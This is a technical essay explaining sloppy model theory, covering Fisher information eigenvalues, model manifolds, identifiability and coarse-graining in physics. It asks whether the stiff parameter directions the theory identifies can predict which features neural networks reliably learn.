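# Whether sloppy model theory predicts which features neural networks will reliably learn

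## The question and the concepts behind it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, which are tuned during training until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Two networks that start training from different random values usually finish with very different weights, yet they often perform equally well and respond to the same inputs with similar patterns of internal activity. Sloppy model theory, which grew out of work on models of biochemical reactions, offers a possible explanation. According to the theory, the behaviour of a model with many parameters usually depends on only a few combinations of them, while the others can vary widely with little effect. If neural networks behave this way, researchers might also be able to use the theory to predict what a network will learn from a given dataset.

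### Different weights, similar activity

Networks trained from different random starts can end up with very different weights. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image classifiers from several random starts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They treated each network's weights as one long vector and found that the vectors from two starts were "essentially orthogonal", with a cosine similarity near zero. The networks also disagreed about the labels of many individual pictures.

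Very small disturbances can produce such a split. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network early in training, altered one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness held fixed. Altering a single weight near the start led the copies to different solutions, meaning that the error rises along the straight line between their weights. The same disturbance had much less effect when they applied it as early as 0.5% of the way through training.

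Part of this difference could be trivial. The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so shuffling them along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Kwok and colleagues therefore matched up the neurons of the two copies before comparing them, but the barrier between the solutions did not shrink. They could not rule out that a better matching method would remove it, but they thought this unlikely.

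Separately trained networks agree more in their internal activity than in their weights. *FlowGenesis* (2026) tested networks that adjust their own size during training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Networks that differed only in their random seed gave the same label to about 91% of the pictures and scored 0.87 to 0.91 on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure from 0 to 1 of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs in their internal activity. Their weight similarity was only 0.41 to 0.45. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews wider evidence that similar activity appears across random starts, network widths, architectures and training sets, and to some extent even between vision models and language models. It adds that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure of similarity used.

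Networks described as "similar" can still differ. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 20 pairs of networks had different training histories and then received the same further training. Sixteen pairs reached matching accuracy within 10,000 updates. At that point, a score for the difference in their internal activity was still 0.139, clearly above zero, and the paired networks disagreed on about 3% of examples.

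### Parameters, predictions, representations and features

A parameter is any adjustable number in a model. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights and biases. A network's prediction is its output for a given input, and its behaviour on a fixed list of inputs is its outputs for all of them. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that the network produces for each input at a given layer. Philosophers often define the word more narrowly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reserve it for internal components whose function is to encode information about something outside the system, and they note that machine-learning researchers also use it loosely for any pattern of activity. Similarity scores measure representations in this loose sense.

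Two networks can therefore resemble each other in their outputs or in the activity of their intermediate layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of the available measures, calls the first functional similarity and the second representational similarity, and treats each as a partial view of how similar the networks are.

"Feature" is harder to define. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, have used the word for several different objects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in a layer's activity, and nodes in a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). Williams and colleagues point to a deeper ambiguity. The word sometimes means the part of the network that encodes a property, and sometimes the property itself, such as positive sentiment in a sentence.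 A workable definition that combines the two is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in a layer's activity.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a causal condition in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They define a feature as a geometric structure in a network's activity whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and also affects how the network expresses it. They warn that a structure that meets this definition may be only one of several for the same concept. For instance, a direction that makes a language model refuse requests may not be the only place where the model encodes refusal. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of "feature" among the open problems of deep learning theory, so any claim about which features networks learn is somewhat vague.

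A network reliably learns a feature if the feature comes back when someone trains again under changed conditions. How strong a claim this is depends on what changes:

- Across seeds: the architecture and the data stay the same, and only the random start and the order of the examples differ.
- Across architectures: the design of the network changes too, say from a convolutional network to a transformer.
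- Across datasets: the network sees a different sample of data, or a different collection altogether.

Success at one grade does not guarantee success at another. The boldest version of the idea, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls strong universality, holds that the same core features and circuits will arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. There is evidence against this even among networks that differ only in their random seed. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), small networks learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. They all used variants of one algorithm, but networks with the same architecture could differ in which of the group's building blocks they used and the order they learned them in.

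Whether a feature counts as "coming back" depends on how one compares the networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which examined transformers up to the size of the small language model Pythia-70m, reports that the feature directions of two seeds agree only after a rotation that maps one network's activity onto the other's. Someone who compared the raw directions would conclude that the networks had learned different features.

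### The Fisher information matrix

Sloppy model theory measures how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change. Suppose that a model with parameters θ assigns a probability p(x|θ) to each possible outcome x. For an image classifier, x is the label, and one averages over the pictures. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the predictions of two parameter settings:

D(θ ‖ θ′) = Σₓ p(x|θ) · ( log p(x|θ) − log p(x|θ′) )

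*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes the divergence between θ and θ′ as how much more likely θ is than θ′ to produce the data typical of θ. The smaller the divergence, the more data one needs to tell the two settings apart. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two settings make the same predictions.

Now let θ′ = θ + δ, with δ a small change. The divergence has its minimum at δ = 0, so the terms linear in δ vanish and the quadratic terms dominate:

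D(θ ‖ θ + δ) ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ

The coefficients Fᵢⱼ make up the Fisher information matrix. One can compute them from the model's own probabilities:

Fᵢⱼ = Σₓ p(x|θ) · (∂ log p(x|θ)/∂θᵢ) · (∂ log p(x|θ)/∂θⱼ)

A diagonal entry Fᵢᵢ gives the sensitivity to one parameter alone, which can mislead because parameters can compensate for one another. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which many parameters control the same mechanism. The model is sensitive to each of them individually, but changes to several at once can cancel out.

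Each eigenvector of F is a combination of parameters, and a step of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the divergence by ½λε². Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy. *Bayesian Renormalization* (2023) notes that two models that differ only along sloppy directions "will be very hard to distinguish". The eigenvalue also limits how precisely the position along an eigenvector can be estimated from data. With n independent observations, any unbiased estimate has a standard error of at least 1/√(nλ).

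Some changes to a neural network's parameters have no effect on its predictions. In a network whose neurons output either zero or their input, whichever is larger, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction the same. Such symmetries give eigenvalues of exactly zero. Quinn and colleagues separate them from sloppiness proper, where parameter combinations are almost interchangeable and the eigenvalues are small. Transtrum and colleagues stress that the eigenvalues also depend on the units of the parameters, although the predictions do not. A model counts as sloppy only if its eigenvalues are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over several powers of ten, so a few sloppy directions are not enough. This pattern of eigenvalues appears in models from many sciences.

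### An example with two weights

Take a model that predicts a number y from two inputs:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise

Suppose the noise has variance 1, and the two inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.99, as readings from two thermometers in the same room might after suitable scaling. The derivative of the prediction with respect to each weight is the matching input, so the Fisher matrix for one observation is the correlation matrix of the inputs, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 off it.

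Its eigenvalues are 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 and 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The larger eigenvalue corresponds to both weights rising together, so the sum w₁ + w₂ is stiff. The difference w₁ − w₂, which changes when one weight rises as the other falls, has the smaller eigenvalue and is sloppy. Precision is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so the data determine the sum about √(1.99/0.01) ≈ 14 times more precisely than the difference.

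Suppose both true weights are 1. A fit to 100 observations recovers the sum, 2, with a standard error of about 0.1, but the difference, 0, with a standard error of about 1.4. One sample might give weights of 1.7 and 0.3, and another 0.3 and 1.7. Each fit relies mostly on a different thermometer, yet on a typical input their predictions differ by only about 0.2, well below the noise. Transtrum and colleagues explain that a model can predict well with badly determined parameters as long as the new predictions depend on the same stiff combinations as the data did.

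If the thermometers disagree, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the two fits predict 1.4 and −1.4. The difference between the weights was sloppy only because the inputs almost never disagreed. In this model the Fisher matrix does not depend on the weights, so the data alone determine which direction is stiff. In a neural network the matrix also depends on the current weights, which makes it much harder to say what separately trained networks have in common.

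### From stiff directions to shared features

Several researchers have suspected that the flexibility of sloppy parameters and the similarity of trained networks are connected. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) call the dependence of large-scale behaviour on a few parameter combinations "parameter-space compression", and assert that in artificial networks it "underlies the convergence of representations across initialisations and model architectures". They support this with the same two earlier studies they cite for the convergence itself. Their own experiment, on a network with a fixed random core, uses a different measure of compression and does not examine the Fisher eigenvalues, so their claim is best read as a hypothesis.

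Spelled out, the hypothesis needs four premises to reach a conclusion about features:

Premise 1: The predictions of a trained network depend on only a few combinations of its parameters.

Premise 2: The data and the task fix what those combinations control, so that different networks share it.

Premise 3: Networks that share it must form similar internal representations.

Premise 4: The shared parts of those representations are the features that interpretability researchers look for.

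Conclusion: An analysis of stiff directions can predict which features networks will reliably learn.

Premise 1 concerns a single network and the immediate neighbourhood of its weights, which is all that the Fisher matrix describes. Premise 2 has to cover networks that are far apart in weight space, such as two with orthogonal weight vectors, and networks with different architectures, whose parameters do not correspond. The stiff directions of such networks can be compared only by the changes in prediction that they produce.

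If the first two premises hold, they explain why networks with different weights make similar predictions. They do not explain why the networks would have similar representations, because the Fisher matrix measures only changes in the output. For example, in a network whose hidden layer feeds a linear output, multiplying the hidden activity by ten along some direction and dividing the matching output weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. Premise 3 therefore requires something that stops training from producing such distortions. The premise does not always hold in practice. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) includes image classifiers with nearly equal test losses but highly dissimilar representations.

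Premise 4 has a different gap, because the argument needs a rule for getting from stiff directions, which are combinations of parameters, to features, which are part of the network's activity. Even a perfect match between two networks' overall patterns of activity would not supply that rule, since the same pattern can be divided into features in different ways.

The conclusion also needs a standard for what counts as a prediction. Training many networks, collecting the features that recur, and then calling whatever produced them stiff would only describe the result after the fact, and no experiment could contradict it. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to make claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check. Their example is the scaling law, the regular way in which error falls as networks and datasets grow. Their decisive test of an explanation is whether it predicts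 how fast error falls before anyone measures it, and so far no theory does so robustly across realistic settings.

The same standard applies to features. Before training the new networks, a researcher would compute the stiff directions from the data, or from one trained network, and use a rule fixed in advance to list which features should recur and which should not. The list would also have to beat simpler guesses, such as ranking properties by how often they occur in the training data. Correctly forecasting how many dimensions two networks will share, or their average similarity score, would be a success for the theory, but it would not show that the theory can predict which features they share. The forecast must also be falsifiable, so it would count as wrong if features predicted to recur were missing from half of the new networks, or if features predicted not to recur kept appearing.

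## What makes a model sloppy

The weights in the two-thermometer example could compensate for each other because the two inputs were almost identical. Parameters can also do this in a model with a single input and perfect data, if their effects on the output have similar shapes.

### A sum of decaying exponentials

Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of N radioactive elements, and a detector records only their total radiation. If element i decays at rate γᵢ, the signal at time t is

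y(t) = exp(−γ₁t) + exp(−γ₂t) + … + exp(−γ_N t)

Recovering the rates from this signal is hard. Every term starts at 1 and falls smoothly towards 0, so a slower decay in one element can offset a faster decay in another. For example, the rates 1 and 2 give almost the same curve as two rates of 1.4. Both curves start at 2, and they always differ by less than 0.04.

Waterfall, Casey and colleagues (2006), in *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, calculated how sensitive the signal is to the rates. They used the logarithms of the rates as parameters, so that only relative changes count, and spaced the measurements evenly in the logarithm of time. Apart from a constant factor, the Fisher matrix then has the entries

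Fᵢⱼ = γᵢγⱼ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)²

For the rates 1 and 2, the diagonal entries are 1/4 and the off-diagonal entries are 2/9, so the eigenvalues are 17/36 and 1/36, a ratio of 17. Moving in the stiff direction raises both rates by the same proportion, while moving in the sloppy direction raises one and lowers the other. The ratio of the eigenvalues falls to about 2 for the rates 1 and 10, whose curves look quite different, and rises to 881 for the rates 1 and 1.1.

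The range grows quickly with more elements. For twelve common radioactive isotopes with half-lives under 100 days, Waterfall and colleagues found that each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, and that the smallest was 10¹⁰ times smaller than the largest. They had assumed the correct model and complete data, so neither a wrong equation nor a shortage of measurements can explain the result. A large number of parameters does not explain it either. When they fitted a plane in 48 dimensions to 68 data points, the eigenvalues did not show the sloppy pattern.

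### Seventeen models from systems biology

Researchers first noticed sloppiness in a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) describes how an earlier team fitted the model's 48 parameters, mostly reaction rates, to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The fit left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50. The model still gave precise predictions of what the cells would do under new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

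To find out whether this model was unusual, Gutenkunst and colleagues collected 17 models from the literature, mostly through a public database. The models describe systems such as circadian rhythms, metabolism and cell signalling. Each is a set of differential equations for the concentrations of molecules, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. The team treated the published parameter values as correct and calculated how much small relative changes in them would alter the concentrations over time. They averaged the squared changes in concentration over all the molecules and, where feasible, all the experimental conditions in each model's original paper.

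All 17 models were sloppy. Their eigenvalues were roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and in 16 of them the eigenvalues spanned more than a factor of a million. The effect of a step on the predictions grows with the square root of the eigenvalue, so in those 16 models a step along the sloppiest direction must be over 1,000 times as long as one along the stiffest to have the same effect. Because of the even spacing, no natural cutoff separates the important combinations from the unimportant ones, and the number of directions that count as stiff depends on how precise the predictions need to be.

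When Gutenkunst and colleagues set every concentration and rate constant in the growth-factor model to 1, the eigenvalues still covered five powers of ten, so the mix of very fast and very slow reactions in biochemical models cannot be the only cause of this model's sloppiness. The survey is good evidence that sloppiness is common among models of this type, but all 17 are systems of differential equations, so the result may not hold for other kinds of models.

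The eigenvectors were harder to interpret than the eigenvalues. Most of them mixed many parameters, and Gutenkunst and colleagues point out that a stiff eigenvector can include arbitrary amounts of unimportant directions alongside the combination that matters. The stiffest direction may therefore not correspond to a mechanism that a biologist would recognise. This casts some doubt on Premise 4, which depends on stiff directions leading to recognisable features.

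### Good predictions from uncertain parameters

More data of the same kind would not have helped much. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how uncertain the parameters would be if each model had 100 times as many data points as parameters, with an error of 10% on each point. In most of the models, many parameters still had uncertainties above 100%.

They then compared two ways of making the growth-factor model predict the activity of a signalling protein, ERK, after a dose of growth factor with one branch of the network blocked. The first, fitting the model to 68 data points, gave a tight prediction. The second was to measure the parameters one by one. Only 24 of them affect this prediction, but an experimenter would have to measure all 24 to within 25% to do about as well as the fit. If 23 were measured that precisely but the rate of one activation step could lie anywhere in a thousandfold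 range, the prediction would probably be useless. The same was true for about 18 of the 24 parameters.

The individual measurements determine each parameter far more precisely than the fit does, but predictions based on them are worse. Their errors are independent, so some of the combined error falls along stiff directions, where it strongly affects the predictions. The fit's errors are much larger but correlated, so if one rate is too high, errors in the others compensate for it.

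An uncertain parameter can therefore still affect a model's predictions. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) gives an example from a model of yeast fermenting sugar into ethanol. Two of the model's constants are highly correlated, and the data determine both poorly. Changing one alone alters the predicted amount of ethanol late in the process, but a suitable change in the other cancels the effect.

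### The shape of the model manifold

Eigenvalues describe only small changes around one set of parameter values. Plotting a model's predictions shows everything it can do. Quinn and colleagues illustrate this with two decaying exponentials. If the signal is measured at three times, each pair of decay rates gives three predictions, which are the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional prediction space. Varying the rates sweeps out a curved surface called the model manifold. The data are also a point in this space, and fitting the model means finding the point on the surface closest to the data.

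The surface has an edge where one rate goes to infinity, so that its exponential vanishes and a single decaying element remains. It has another edge where the two rates are equal. Each edge is itself a simpler model with only one free parameter.

The manifold's edges give it a finite width in each direction. To measure the widths, one starts from the best fit and follows a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface, both ways along each eigenvector until it reaches an edge. Quinn and colleagues show measurements for models from several sciences, in which the widths shrink by a roughly constant factor from one direction to the next, over many orders of magnitude. They call this shape a hyper-ribbon, by analogy with a ribbon, which is long, fairly narrow and very thin. Stiff parameter directions correspond to the manifold's long dimensions, and sloppy ones to its thin dimensions.

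Local and global measures of sloppiness usually agree. Transtrum and colleagues report that, when parameters are expressed as logarithms, the square roots of the Fisher eigenvalues reliably approximate the manifold's widths. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about the whole manifold from a calculation at one point, at least for the models in that study.

### Why the widths shrink

Quinn and colleagues trace the hyper-ribbon shape to the smoothness of the predictions. Take a model that predicts a curve y(t) for times between −T and T, with T less than 1. Suppose that whatever the parameters are, the curve has a Taylor series

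y(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …

in which no coefficient is larger than 1 in size. Keeping only the first N terms then causes an error of at most

Tᴺ + Tᴺ⁺¹ + Tᴺ⁺² + … = Tᴺ / (1 − T)

For T = ½ this is 2¹⁻ᴺ, so each extra term halves the largest possible error. Ten terms bring it down to about 0.002, so every curve the model can produce lies that close to a polynomial with ten coefficients, even if the model has thousands of parameters.

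Even those ten coefficients are far from equally important. The values of the polynomial at N measurement times t₀, …, t_{N−1} depend on the coefficients through the Vandermonde matrix V, whose entries are powers of the times:

f(tⱼ) = Σₖ Vⱼₖ aₖ, with Vⱼₖ = (tⱼ)ᵏ

The allowed coefficients fill a cube, and V maps the cube to a slanted box in prediction space. The box's volume is proportional to the determinant of V, which is the product of all the gaps between pairs of measurement times. For five measurements spaced 0.2 apart, the product is only about 0.00003. The box is flat because the higher powers of t have similar shapes and can replace one another, much as the exponentials could.

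Quinn and colleagues cite a proof that the manifold fits inside an ellipsoid whose j-th longest axis is at most proportional to ρ⁻ʲ, where ρ is greater than 1 and depends on how smooth the predictions are. This bound means that the widths shrink geometrically, which cannot be inferred from a small volume alone. The same ellipsoid encloses the manifolds of three quite different models, which describe a sum of exponentials, the speed of an enzyme reaction and the number of people infected in an epidemic.

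The argument is more intuitive in terms of interpolation. Once a smooth curve's value at one time is known, its values at nearby times cannot be very different. A second measurement narrows the possibilities further, and after several the whole curve is nearly fixed. Each measurement corresponds to a slice through the manifold, and each slice is narrower than the one before.

The argument depends on the model's limited flexibility. For example, no choice of decay rates can make a sum of exponentials jump up and down between measurements. If a model could produce any list of outputs, its manifold would fill prediction space and have no thin directions. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) points out that large neural networks are this flexible, since they can fit even random labels, so any hyper-ribbon in their training needs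 a different explanation. The proof for smooth models therefore does not directly support Premise 1.

### Does sloppiness depend on the choice of parameters?

Fisher eigenvalues depend on the units chosen for the parameters, which is awkward for a theory that relies on them. Changing units is only the simplest case. Transtrum and colleagues note that a linear change of parameters can turn the Fisher matrix into any other matrix with positive eigenvalues.

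Waterfall and colleagues show that changing a model's parameters can remove its sloppiness without changing the curves it can produce. Their example is a polynomial fitted to data between x = 0 and x = 1. If the parameters are the coefficients of 1, x, x² and so on, the Fisher matrix is sloppy. Even for a straight line, the larger eigenvalue is about 19 times the smaller. But the same polynomials can be written as sums of Legendre polynomials, which have distinct shapes and cannot replace one another. If the parameters are the coefficients of these sums, every eigenvalue is exactly 1.

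One reply is that some parameters are more natural than others. Gutenkunst and colleagues argue that reaction rates and binding strengths belong to the biological system, and are not the modeller's arbitrary choice, because experiments and evolution both act on them. A similar defence works for neural networks, because training adjusts the weights directly.

Physicists have also proposed using the manifold's widths to avoid the problem of units. These widths are measured along geodesics, whose lengths depend only on the predictions and the measurement noise, so relabelling the parameters does not change them. But this works only if the manifold has edges. A polynomial with unrestricted coefficients can produce arbitrarily large predictions, so its manifold is infinitely wide in every direction. Limiting the coefficients makes the widths finite, but they then depend on the chosen limits.

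LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, reject the eigenvalue definition. Their example is a model that estimates the means of several independent quantities whose noise levels differ by many orders of magnitude. Its Fisher eigenvalues can have the sloppy pattern, yet the model predicts no better than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters.

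They propose to define sloppiness by predictive performance. Let U be the average penalty for predicting a new observation, measured as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For an ordinary model with K parameters and many observations N,

U ≈ H₀ + K/(2N)

where H₀ is the penalty that would remain if one knew the true parameters. LaMont and Wiggins define the learning capacity as C = −N² dU/dN, which equals K/2 for an ordinary model. A model is sloppy in their sense if its learning capacity is below K/2, meaning that it learns as if it had fewer parameters.

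They tested this with 100 observations from a mixture of two exponentials with unknown rates and proportions, a model with three free parameters. When the two components were equally common and had rates of 1 and 10, the learning capacity was 1.5, as expected for three parameters. When the second component was absent, it fell to 0.61, close to the 0.5 of a model with one parameter. The same model can therefore be sloppy at some parameter values and not at others.

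This definition does not depend on units, and it measures something modellers care about. However, it depends on the amount of data, since an ordinary model that reaches K/2 with plentiful data can fall below it when data are scarce. A serious drawback for predicting features is that it gives an effective number of parameters without identifying which parameter combinations they are.

### Identifiability and the choice of experiments

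Chis and colleagues argue that some modellers confused sloppiness with a lack of identifiability when they took the 2007 survey to mean that nobody could ever determine the parameters of sloppy models. A model is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would fix its parameters, and practically identifiable if real data would fix them with reasonable precision. Chis and colleagues examined six sloppy models, including the one with 48 parameters, and found that perfect data would at least distinguish the true values from all others nearby.

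Sloppy models can be practically identifiable too. One of the six models describes a chain of 14 reactions with 16 parameters. With measurements of only the first and last substances, its eigenvalues spanned about 20 powers of ten. Spreading the same number of measurements over all 14 substances reduced the span to about six powers of ten. After adding well-chosen experiments, Chis and colleagues could estimate the parameters with an average uncertainty of 4.7% and a maximum of 10.5%, although the model was still sloppy.

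Sloppiness compares the eigenvalues with one another, while the precision of an estimate depends on their actual size. An experiment that halves every uncertainty therefore leaves the ratios unchanged. Reducing sloppiness can even be the wrong goal. In a model of six interacting genes, Chis and colleagues looked for the best set of experiments within a fixed budget. The set that minimised sloppiness left an average uncertainty of 22.8%. Another set, chosen to improve the estimate of the worst-determined combination of parameters, left 16.9%, even though its eigenvalues were spread over a range about 24 times wider.

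Part of this dispute is about words. Chis and colleagues call a model sloppy if its smallest eigenvalue is less than about a thousandth of its largest, whether or not the eigenvalues are evenly spaced. Gutenkunst and colleagues had claimed only that fits often leave many parameters uncertain, and acknowledged that experiments designed to isolate each parameter would remove the sloppiness. Quinn and colleagues accept that a sloppy model can have well-determined parameters. Their example is the standard model of cosmology, whose parameters are all known precisely thanks to very good measurements of the cosmic microwave background.

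In *Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design*, Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) returned to the 48-parameter model and searched by computer for experiments that would complement one another. The candidate experiments combined different doses of growth factor with increases or decreases in gene activity. Five experiments together were enough to determine every parameter to within 10%.

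Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna (2011) replied in *Comment on "Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design"* that part of the improvement came from a much larger effective number of data points. Another weakness was that the calculation used the true parameter values to choose the experiments. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013) removed this second weakness in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*. They started from wrong values, chose the most informative of 150,475 candidate experiments, simulated it with noise, refitted the model and repeated the process. After the initial experiment, six more brought every parameter's uncertainty below 10%.

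The objection about the amount of data still has some merit. Each simulated experiment recorded 32 substances at 100 times, so the seven experiments supplied 22,400 data points, compared with 68 in the original fit. But the amount of data doesn't fully explain the result, because six experiments picked at random worked less well. The method also still succeeded with only five time points per experiment, using at most 12 experiments.

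All these simulations assumed the model's equations were correct. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, warn that real models leave out many details, and that an experiment designed to reveal a sloppy parameter may also make an omitted detail important. Hagen and colleagues saw this happen when they added one weak reaction to the simulated cell but not to the model. The model fitted the initial experiment and the first two designed ones, but failed on the third.

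Sloppiness therefore depends on the model, its parametrization and the set of observations. The growth-factor model had the same equations and 48 parameters throughout these studies, but the original experiments left every parameter uncertain, while the designed experiments determined them all. The weights parametrize a neural network, and the observations are its outputs on a chosen set of inputs. A direction that is sloppy on photographs of animals might be stiff on photographs of handwriting, so anyone making a forecast from stiff directions has to specify the inputs.

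## How simple theories emerge from complicated models in physics

In physics, it is easier to isolate how observations affect sloppiness, because physicists can make their observations coarser in regular steps and calculate the Fisher matrix at each step. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) does this for a model of moving particles and a model of a magnet. Physicists already knew which few quantities matter in these systems at large scales, so the calculation also tests whether the stiff directions correspond to those quantities.

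### Particles hopping along a line

In the first model, all the particles start at one site in a row of sites. At each time step, a particle stays where it is or hops up to three sites left or right, and seven parameters set the probabilities of these moves. After t steps, the observer measures the density of particles at every site, with the same error at each.

Physicists describe such motion over long times with the diffusion equation, which has only three parameters: the rate at which particles appear or disappear, their average drift, and the diffusion constant, which sets how fast the particles spread out. Particles can also appear in the hopping model, because Machta and colleagues do not require its seven probabilities to add up to 1.

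After one step, the density at each site is just the probability of the move that leads there. Each measurement determines one parameter, so the Fisher matrix is the identity and all seven eigenvalues equal 1. After several steps, particles can reach the same site by many routes. If ρₜ(j) is the density at site j and θ_μ is the probability of moving μ sites, then

∂ρₜ(j)/∂θ_μ = t · ρₜ₋₁(j − μ)

Changing one parameter therefore changes the density in proportion to t times a shifted copy of the density one step earlier. At t = 1 the earlier density is a single spike, so its shifted copies do not overlap. At later times it is a broad hump, and copies shifted by a site or two are almost the same. The parameters can then compensate for one another, much as the decay rates did in the sum of exponentials.

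A version with only three moves (left, stay and right), each with probability 1/3, is small enough to work out by hand. Its eigenvalues are:

| Time steps | Particle creation (all three rise) | Drift (right rises, left falls) | Spread (left and right rise, stay falls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 5.24 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

After three steps, an observer already needs 57 times as much data to determine the spread as precisely as the particle creation.

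For the full model at late times, Machta and colleagues derive the approximate scaling

λₙ ∼ t² · (N²/Dt)ⁿ⁺¹ᐟ², for n = 0, 1, 2, …

where N is the longest hop and D is the diffusion constant. The eigenvalue for particle creation (n = 0) grows as t³ᐟ², and the one for drift (n = 1) grows as t¹ᐟ². The eigenvalue for the diffusion constant (n = 2) slowly shrinks, as t⁻¹ᐟ². Later eigenvalues, which describe the skewness and finer details of the cloud's shape, shrink faster still. Each is smaller than the one before by a factor of about Dt/N², which is roughly the square of the cloud's width divided by the longest hop. The sloppiness of this model thus has a known cause, the ratio between the scale of the observations and the scale of the individual hops.

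The formula also explains why the diffusion equation has only three parameters. If particles cannot appear or vanish, the creation rate is zero, and symmetry can make the drift zero too. But random motion always spreads the particles out, so the diffusion constant is never zero and matters more than the finer details.

Transtrum and colleagues illustrate the result with two different rules for random steps, one with a triangular distribution and one with a square distribution. After one step, an observer can easily tell the two resulting clouds apart. But the rules have the same average step and the same variance, and after several steps the clouds are indistinguishable. Systems with different microscopic rules end up making the same predictions, which is the kind of result Premise 2 requires for neural networks.

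### A magnet at its critical point

In diffusion, small-scale fluctuations average out. Some systems are harder to simplify because they fluctuate at every scale. The standard example is the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to align, and at the critical temperature, patches of aligned spins occur in all sizes.

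Machta and colleagues used a 64 by 64 grid with 13 parameters: a magnetic field and the couplings between each spin and its near neighbours. They started from the usual form of the model, which has no field and only allows interactions between adjacent spins, and calculated the effect of small changes to the parameters. In models of this type, the Fisher entry for two parameters is the covariance of the quantities they multiply in the energy. The field's diagonal entry, for example, is the variance of the sum of all the spins. The team could therefore estimate the whole matrix from simulated grids.

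When every spin is visible, two eigenvalues become large near the critical point. One belongs to the magnetic field and the other to a combination of couplings that shifts the critical temperature, which is equivalent to changing the temperature. The remaining eigenvalues are of similar size.

The team then hid half of the spins in a checkerboard pattern, then half of the rest, and so on, while still generating the configurations on the full grid. Hiding data can never increase a Fisher eigenvalue. The eigenvalues for temperature and field hardly fell, while successive groups of the others shrank at steady rates, consistent with factors of 2, 8 and 32 per round. After four rounds, when one spin in 16 is still visible, those factors compound to 16, about 4,000 and about a million.

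Temperature and field are also the two quantities that the renormalization group picks out. This is a method for working out how the description of a system changes as one zooms out. Each zoom by a factor b removes fine detail and describes the rest with new parameters, so that a small departure u from the critical model becomes

u′ = bʸ u

Physicists call a departure relevant if y is positive, which makes it grow, and irrelevant if y is negative, which makes it fade. In the two-dimensional Ising model, only departures in magnetic field (y = 15/8) and temperature (y = 1) are relevant.

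Machta and colleagues kept the original parameters and changed only what the observer could see. They showed that most Fisher eigenvalues then change by a factor of b²ʸ⁻ᵈ per zoom, where d is the number of dimensions. The eigenvalues for temperature and field persist because both parameters affect long-distance fluctuations, which can still be measured from the remaining spins. They say that relevant directions are exactly those whose eigenvalues do not shrink, but by their formula, a relevant direction with y between 0 and d/2 would have a shrinking eigenvalue. The Ising model has no such direction, so the two classifications agree there.

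Both models become sloppy only when the observations are coarse. At the microscopic scale, the hopping model has seven equal eigenvalues, and the Ising model at its critical point has two large ones and a cluster of others, rather than the even spread over many powers of ten that marks a sloppy model. Machta and colleagues conclude that models in systems biology are likewise sloppy only when the experiments measure collective behaviour, which fits the results on experimental design. They acknowledge, however, that many sciences lack a clear gap between the microscopic scale and the scale of observation, so sloppiness in those fields cannot be traced to a ratio of scales.

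### Different models that become the same

Coarse observation can make two models with different structures identical. Transtrum, Hart and Qiu (2014), in *Information topology identifies emergent model classes*, give an example with a chain of three spins. Coupling J₁ links the first spin to the second, and J₂ links the second to the third. If nobody observes the middle spin, the other two behave as though a single coupling J linked them directly. In units where the temperature is 1,

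tanh J = tanh J₁ · tanh J₂

Couplings of 1 and 1 therefore give the same observations as couplings of 2 and about 0.7. Couplings of −1 and −1 also give the same observations, because the two minus signs cancel. An observer of the outer spins cannot tell whether the middle spin tends to align with its neighbours or to oppose them.

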